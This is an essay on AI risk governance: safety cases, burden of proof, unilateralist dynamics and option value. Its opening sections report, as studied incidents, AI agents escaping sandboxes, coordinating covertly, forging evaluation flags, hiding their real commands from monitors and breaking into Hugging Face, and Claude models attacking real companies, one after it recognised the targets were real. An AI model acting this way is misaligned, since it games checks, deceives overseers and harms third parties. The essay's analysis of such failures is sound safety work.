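*The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that people become overconfident about controlling nuclear crises when they leave luck out of the explanation. Because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully, they credit good management. Yet the American officials who considered invading Cuba didn't know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons, so they couldn't have been managing that danger. To separate control from luck, one has to find out what prevented the disaster and whether anyone had put it in place for that purpose.

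### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. Some agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could have completed as instructed. They soon worked out how to forge the flags, but believed that the scoring program would read their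 transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the forged flags would have passed.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had started leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages in May, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed part of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed testing on 7 July,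 but agents were on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. They resemble the eroded rings because OpenAI let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June and resumed testing two days after the discovery of 5 July. But the engineers Vaughan studied had examined the damage for years and agreed to tolerate it, whereas OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the messages between agents. That is more a failure to pass on information than a gradual lowering of standards, though it had the same effect.

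None of OpenAI's safeguards stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The investigators don't know why the runs ended. Unless someone finds that a safeguard ended them, the drop in activity looks like chance.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to help separate real alarms from routine noise. The safeguard worked, but it belonged to the victim, and by then the agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems. They had also operated over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

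The damage was also limited because the agents were looking for clues about a scorer, an aim nobody had chosen for them as a precaution. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while investigating a separate alarm about its own systems.

Even the history of the incident is uncertain. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the agents had disguised their actions by showing a harmless command in place of the one that had run. The cases that the investigators found were small tests. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught no lies but were "not confident" they would have noticed any. Wijk said in The Indian Express'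 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the main problem was credulity, because the model often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI assistants this time but expects that to change.

### Three companies that Claude broke into

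OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests.

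Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, that were involved in three incidents. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of finding none of them. The company's record had looked clean for three months because nobody had searched it properly. Once the company started searching, it found all three incidents by the following day. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

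The three cases ended differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose website shared the name of its fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time it recognised that the system was real, and each time it carried on. Anthropic doesn't identify any safeguard that stopped it.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a booby-trapped program to PyPI, a public library of software written in the Python language. The program ran on 15 real systems, and through one of them Claude obtained a security company's credentials and got further into its systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the program after about an hour. This was a safeguard, but an outside organisation had provided it and it acted after the harm had begun.
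- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped. If Anthropic's training reliably produces this response, it is a safeguard too, but a single case can't establish that.

Mythos 5 also nearly stopped. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the program would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

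### Errors found and corrected

A more hopeful reading of these incidents is that AI companies may be starting to learn from failures as aviation did. Flying became safe because investigators studied crashes and near misses and the industry acted on what they found. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and began to rebuild its security. It also points out that the tests deliberately left out the protections in its customers' versions. In preliminary experiments, its normal product set-up reduced the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

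Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism", partly because the newest of its three models was the one that stopped. It regards its own incidents mainly as operational failures because Claude had false information about where it was. In October, the company gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

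METR also treated its own near misses as warnings. Earlier in 2026, thieves stole one of its access keys and ran up charges, and other attackers later probed its systems without reaching internal data. METR (2026) believes it lost no sensitive information, but it still spent more on security. It wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents across several companies by May, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

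The hopeful reading is right that people learned far more from these failures than they would have from another month without any, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect correction to keep working. OpenAI had already found and corrected an error on 5 July, and its agents got round the correction within three days. Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. OpenAI measured its customer protections with tests it devised after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the figures can't show how well they would have dealt with a surprise.

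Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her personal judgement, as nobody has a way to measure that distance. But if no further warning comes, the corrections that companies made in the summer of 2026 will have to work on more capable models without being tested by another survivable failure.

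## How much evidence of safety to demand before going ahead

If a system's failure might leave nobody able to correct it, developers need evidence that the system is safe before they launch it. People must then decide who has to supply that evidence and how small a risk the evidence must show.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. If nobody can tell whether a system is safe, the launch goes ahead when critics have to show that it is dangerous, but waits when the developer has to show that it is safe. The burden makes no difference when the evidence clearly favours one side, so it matters most for new technology, where evidence is scarce.

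Anthropic (2026) tested whether its models could help somebody make a biological weapon. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too limited to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more capable models are available by the time they end. Anthropic took on the burden of proving its models safe and added safeguards. But when it wanted governments and other companies to act, it had to show that there was a danger, and the same results were weak evidence of one.

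Putting the burden of proof on critics makes sense in ordinary cases, because nobody can prove that an invention will never do harm, and people have wrongly feared many useful ones. If a toaster turns out to be faulty, the maker can withdraw it and pay compensation. But relying on critics to prove danger fails if the first clear evidence would be a catastrophe. Critics also know less about a new AI system than its developer does, and can't test it properly without the developer's permission.

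### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on the company and tell it roughly how much it has to show. In Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration set a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of each failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely.

European regulators explain this figure in their guidance. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided the permitted risk equally among them, which gives 10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9.

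No manufacturer could show by test flights that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, because by the rule of three that would take about 3 billion hours of flying without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers calculate the risk from the parts instead. If two hydraulic systems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But the systems may not be independent. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems.

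Nuclear regulators also set numerical targets. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), wants the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. The operator has to make a safety case for its plant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator starts with a main claim, such as that the reactor will not overheat. It divides this into smaller claims about pumps, power supplies and staff, and gives evidence for each, so that a regulator can see what supports each claim and challenge it.

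A company can also produce a safety case without learning anything from it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

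AI developers can copy the structure of a safety case from other industries more easily than they can supply the numbers it needs. Aviation regulators started from an accident rate that passengers already accepted, and engineers can measure how often a pump fails. Nobody has a comparable figure for how likely a model that doesn't exist yet is to have unsafe goals.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

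The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, also had to assess the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

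Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test, so it may not match the wartime calculation exactly. They compared how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast the air loses energy as fast-moving electrons radiate it away. Most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

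They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could. They assumed that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction, that each reaction released as much energy as any plausible one could, and that all the energy stayed where it was produced. Even so, energy losses always exceeded energy gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The margin was narrowest at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature.

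This is a good safety argument because it identifies how the catastrophe would happen and shows that this mechanism would fail even on pessimistic assumptions. Yet the three physicists admitted that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and they called further work "highly desirable". They also couldn't quite rule out a more complicated kind of burning that they hadn't analysed.

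The numerical limit for this risk often attributed to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, is second-hand and dates from many years after the event. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1946 report gives no probability, and Bethe later insisted that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible. In his memoir, Compton described a stricter standard, under which nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. He thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

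If Compton did use the figure of three in a million, it was less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who might have lived later. None of those people had any say in the decision. Percy Bridgman, a physicist who worried that an underwater test in 1946 might ignite the sea, conceded that he knew little nuclear physics but warned that the case for running even the slightest such risk looked very weak to an outsider.

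### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any safety argument may contain a mistake, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report gives only this figure. To find the real risk, P(X), readers also have to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely the catastrophe is if it is flawed.

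Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 per cent if the argument is flawed.

- **The argument is sound.** This contributes 0.999 × 10^-9, or about one in a billion.
- **The argument is flawed.** This contributes 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5, or 1 in 100,000.

The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument, so making the stated figure smaller hardly helps. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that it would create a disastrous black hole. Even with that figure, the same doubts about the argument would leave the total at about 1 in 100,000.

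A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would end in retraction if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never reach that point. They divide possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
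- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The estimated risk of disaster was below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had relied partly on the earth's survival so far, without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

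A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. How much the flaw matters depends on P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part to estimate. For colliders it is probably well below 1 per cent, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. There is no comparable natural evidence that superintelligence is safe. A company building superintelligence would also be deliberately giving it the abilities it would need to take over.

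Suppose a safety case for a superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 percentage point to the total risk. If the developers reduce the stated risk, which assumes the case is sound, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the total falls only from 1.09 to 1.00 per cent. If they leave the stated risk at 1 in 1,000 but halve the chance of a flaw, the total falls to about 0.6 per cent. They would do better to have other people look for flaws in the argument than to keep refining the calculation.

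They could also add a second argument that works even if the first fails. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate. It also argued that if they didn't, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Arguments that share an assumption, like the ten reassuring studies, give much less protection.

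### Several developers and one mistake

Even a careful standard may fail if every developer applies it separately. Suppose that launching a certain system would be a disaster, and that five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it would be 88 per cent.

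Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, show that this problem arises even if everyone cares only about the common good. The decision falls to the most optimistic person in the group, who has often made a mistake. They propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position would not. If a launch needed the agreement of three of the five developers, the chance of going ahead by mistake would fall from 41 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

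Requiring all five to agree would lower that chance to 1 in 100,000, but it would also block more safe systems. If a system is safe and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would block it 41 per cent of the time. A vote also provides little protection if the developers make the same mistakes. If all five trusted the same faulty test, they would all be wrong 10 per cent of the time, whatever the voting rule.

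*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection, since scientists and reformers have often been right when most people around them disagreed. But when such people were wrong, others could usually repair the damage. So although history is a good guide to whether one should publish an unpopular theory, it is a poor guide to whether a single company should launch something that nobody can withdraw.

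### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Applying this requirement during training is sensible because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

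The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process is meant to work:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, its sandboxes and its monitoring are good enough.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
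4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI also has to be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

The dissenting report protects well against the kind of complacency Haddon-Cave found. The automatic stop might have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, though the staff did respond to the alarm of 27 June and let the test continue. The individual vetoes reverse the unilateralist's curse, because inside the company the most cautious reviewer decides. If three reviewers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a serious danger, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 cases. In practice the chance is probably much higher, because they read the same document and work for the same company, whereas a nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that doesn't share its profits.

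By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It acknowledged that this slowed its releases.

Anthropic's earlier commitment was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer be required to make a "strong argument" that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to following all of its recommendations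 alone.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on the whole industry. If careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another is when competitors also have or will soon have such a model, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments, which it can't yet match.

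These conditions reverse the burden of proof, because Anthropic now needs good evidence about its competitors before its policy obliges it to wait, and in a close race it will seldom have that evidence. Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might achieve little, but the same argument allows every company to go ahead with a risk that none of them would accept alone. Suppose the first launch of a dangerous system carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and each further launch adds one percentage point. If five companies each expect the other four to launch, each can truthfully say that it adds only one point, but together they create a risk of 14 per cent.

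The policy includes some protection against this. If Anthropic relies heavily on such a comparison, it has to say what the absolute risk is, and both its board and the trust that helps oversee the company have to approve the decision. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its commitments. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It has since used that freedom, delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. But this freedom gives outsiders less assurance than a commitment would, because they can't know in advance when the company will use it.

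### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a superintelligence, so requiring one would in effect ban it. Anthropic's policy lists the kinds of evidence that developers might use to argue that an AI won't commit sabotage. For a weak model, they can argue mainly that it isn't capable enough to do great harm, but a superintelligence would be. They can argue that monitors would catch any sabotage, but the monitors would be people the superintelligence could outwit or other AI systems that need safety cases of their own. That leaves evidence that the system has no inclination to deceive or sabotage, which is what developers find hardest to test.

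Supporters of the requirement can accept that it amounts to a ban for now. An airline can't carry passengers in a plane that nobody has shown to be safe, and few people call this a ban on flying. The requirement would also have little effect on most AI, since a simple argument for safety is enough when a system plainly can't do much damage. If developers can't explain why a superintelligence would be safe, launching it would mean relying on luck.

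The comparison with planes is imperfect, because a manufacturer knows what evidence the regulator will accept. AI developers don't, so they might face a ban without knowing how to get it lifted. OpenAI offers a partial answer in *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November. It wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and suggests first testing whether people can still monitor the models reliably. This gives researchers a nearer goal than proving a superintelligence safe, although passing the first threshold wouldn't show that anyone could pass the last.

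Another objection is that such a strict standard would forbid almost everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Evan Hubinger's, for example, is more than 10 per cent. A regulator could therefore set a much looser limit than aviation's one in a billion and still refuse permission. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, developers would have to show that Hubinger's estimate is at least a hundred times too high.

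The more practical difficulty is that a ban would bind only those who obey it. If one country or company demanded a safety case and the rest did not, the developer with the weakest standards might build superintelligence first. Anthropic gives this as its reason for weakening its promise. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary pledges, but it supports a shared requirement that governments enforce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage. OpenAI has also written that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. But each company still decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough.

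## What waiting is worth when a decision cannot be undone

A developer without good enough evidence of safety can wait and look for more, but waiting delays any good the system would do. In the 1970s, economists who studied dams and wilderness worked out how to weigh such a delay against what people might learn in the meantime. They used the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

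### Why averages mislead

Suppose a government could dam a wild valley. Engineers can estimate how much electricity the dam would produce, but nobody knows how much people will value the valley in thirty years. Analysts used to average the valley's possible values and compare the result with the value of the electricity, which treated an uncertain value as though it were certain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, quote a colleague's complaint that studies of pollution damage made the same mistake. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument that year.

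The average leaves out a second decision. If the government builds the dam now, it has to live with it. If it leaves the valley alone, it can decide again when it knows more, and build only if the dam still looks better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out for two periods. Let D be the later benefit of developing the valley and P the later benefit of preserving it, both uncertain today. A planner who waits and learns will get whichever turns out larger, while one who ignores the chance to learn picks whichever has the higher average. The difference between them is

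option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where E means the average over the possibilities. It is never negative, because choosing the better option each time can't do worse on average than always choosing the same one. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, used the averages anyway.

The planner doesn't have to dislike risk for this to hold. Someone willing to swap a certain 20 for a gamble worth 20 on average should still give up something to keep the choice open. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested Henry's prediction that people commit themselves less today when they expect to know more before later choices, and their data strongly supported it.

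### A worked example

Suppose an act can't be undone. It brings +100 with probability 0.8 and −300 with probability 0.2, and not acting is worth 0. Acting now is therefore worth 80 − 60 = 20 on average. Waiting one period shrinks all the payoffs by a tenth, and its value depends on what people learn:

- If the delay reveals the truth, they act only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72.
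- If it catches the bad case half the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × (80 − 30) = 45.
- If it teaches them nothing, waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18.

Very little learning is enough to make waiting better than acting now. If the planner catches a share c of the bad cases by waiting, waiting is worth 18 + 54c, which is more than 20 once c passes about 0.037, or one bad case in 27. A planner who looked only at the average would act now, since 20 is more than both 0 and 18. Even if the truth took 13 periods to appear, waiting would be worth 20.3, slightly more than acting now, but at 14 periods it would be worth less.

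These figures assume that the check never blocks a good act. If it blocks half of the bad cases but a fifth of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.9 × (64 − 30) = 30.6. A check that blocks half of each is no better than a coin toss, so the planner should ignore it, and waiting is again worth 18.

The advantage of waiting also depends on the act being irreversible. If people could back out of the bad case after losing 30 instead of 300, acting at once would be worth 80 − 6 = 74, slightly more than waiting to learn the truth.

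Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways that are easy to confuse. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for somebody who waits from the net value of waiting rather than acting now. In the example, the first is 72 − 18 = 54 and the second is 72 − 20 = 52. The difference matters more when people learn little, because learning can then have some value without justifying the delay. If the delay caught only one bad case in a hundred, learning would still be worth about 0.5 to somebody who waited, but waiting would be worth 18.5, less than the 20 from acting now.

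### What has to happen during the delay

Fisher says the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis similarly says that the option has value only if there is an opportunity to gather new information, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

People can also use the time to make the act safer. Suppose they never find out which case they are in, but reduce the chance of the bad one from 20 to 10 per cent. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (90 − 30) = 54. Even a reduction to 19 per cent would justify one period's delay. On this reckoning, Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model was a loss unless the work on security and alignment succeeded.

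A pause in AI development therefore needs a purpose, and the case for one is strongest when its advocates can say what they expect to learn from it. Another year of tests that the models recognise as tests would add little, but checking an assumption that many safety studies share could be worth a long wait.

### Steps that are only partly irreversible

When an all-or-nothing act can't be undone, the prospect of better information later can only strengthen the case for waiting, because that information is useful only to somebody who hasn't yet acted. Epstein (1980) showed this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, but called the result trivial to derive. He was more interested in decisions that limit later choices without removing them completely. For these, expecting to learn more doesn't always justify more caution today.

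In one of his examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways now or later, but can't turn a highway back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land he should pave now. In another, a person divides her wealth between spending now and saving. If she will learn how well her investments are going to do before she next decides how much to spend, she can adjust in time. She then needs a smaller reserve against bad luck, and may reasonably spend more today even though she can't undo that choice.

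Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her, which Epstein measures by a number α. When α is 1, doubling her spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the prospect of learning doesn't change her savings. It makes her save more when α is below 1 and less when α is above 1. In one example, α is 2, first-period savings earn no interest, and her later investment is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. If she values all three periods equally, she saves 71.1 per cent of her wealth when she expects to learn nothing in time and 70.3 per cent when she expects to learn the result. The prospect of learning therefore reduces her savings slightly here, the opposite of what one might expect.

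A company that orders machines now and hires workers later faces a similar problem. The prospect of better information should make it order fewer machines if workers can easily do the machines' job, but may make it order more if it needs machines and workers together.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that expecting to learn favours caution in more cases than economists had thought. It finds an exception for people who are very unwilling to let their consumption vary between periods, like the saver with a high α. The effect always holds when information becomes more valuable as people keep more flexibility.

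Launching a superintelligence that could permanently take over is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing act, so his exceptions give little support for launching early. The exceptions matter more for smaller steps, such as training a slightly more capable model or building another data centre. A developer that expects much better monitoring next year might reasonably take a few more of these steps now, just as the saver spends more when she expects to be able to adjust. This is reasonable only if the monitoring arrives and the developer can still change course when it does.

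### Learning by acting

Sometimes people can learn which case they are in only by acting. If they also can't make the act safer while they wait, waiting is worth 18 in the example and acting now is worth 20, so they should act at once if they trust the figures. In practice they can often run a smaller trial first. A trial that revealed the truth after one period but reduced the value by 10 would be worth 72 − 10 = 62, much more than either acting fully or waiting.

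Releasing weak AI systems has worked partly as a trial, because companies discovered cheating and disobedience they hadn't predicted. But a trial leaves the choice open only if people can recover from its failure, and it must resemble the full act closely enough to be informative. These requirements conflict for superintelligence, as Yudkowsky's example of the ten-dollar loan illustrates.

### What "irreversible" means

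In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) uses option value to argue that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For example, paying to protect a forest for ten years lets them decide about logging when they know more about what lives there.

But people use the word irreversible loosely, including in some versions of the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that because time runs in one direction, every loss is irreversible in a sense, even an afternoon spent in a traffic jam. That sense is too broad to guide a decision. He distinguishes two more useful senses: an act may take away flexibility that people may need in an uncertain future, or it may destroy something unique that no compensation could replace. An act can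 be irreversible in one of these senses without the other. Spending a large emergency fund takes away flexibility, but the money can be replaced. Burning a family letter destroys something unique, though it may leave nearly all later choices open.

Human extinction is irreversible in both of these senses. Waiting can cause irreversible losses too. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and some of them might live if advanced AI brought better medicine sooner. Bostrom weighs this loss in his model of when to build superintelligence. Each death is a unique loss and ends every option for the person who dies, but humanity as a whole can still change its mind the following year. That difference doesn't make the deaths unimportant, and somebody who is already ill has good reason to object if others count only humanity's options.

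Precautions can be hard to reverse too. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible, and mentions spending on equipment with only one use, with fishing fleets as the usual example. A government that paid for a specialised safety facility couldn't recover the money if the danger proved imaginary. An act's irreversibility is therefore not enough to decide against it, because the alternative may be irreversible too.

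Opportunities can also close because somebody else acts. Suppose that a careless rival might launch first, with a 40 per cent chance of the bad case instead of 20. The rival's launch would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. If the chance of this during the delay is one in three, waiting for the truth is worth about 28, still better than acting now. If the chance is 40 per cent, waiting is worth only about 19, and acting now is slightly better. So a developer can accept Arrow and Fisher's argument and still decide to hurry. A reliable agreement that made the rival wait would bring the value of waiting back up to 72.

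### Gradual adoption of a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), applies this reasoning to a technology such as AI that could spread through the whole economy. In the paper's model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. The harm grows with the technology's abilities, since a system that writes more convincingly, for instance, also produces more convincing disinformation.

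In this model, people become less worried the longer they go without a disaster. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were. While no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and the others follow as μ falls.

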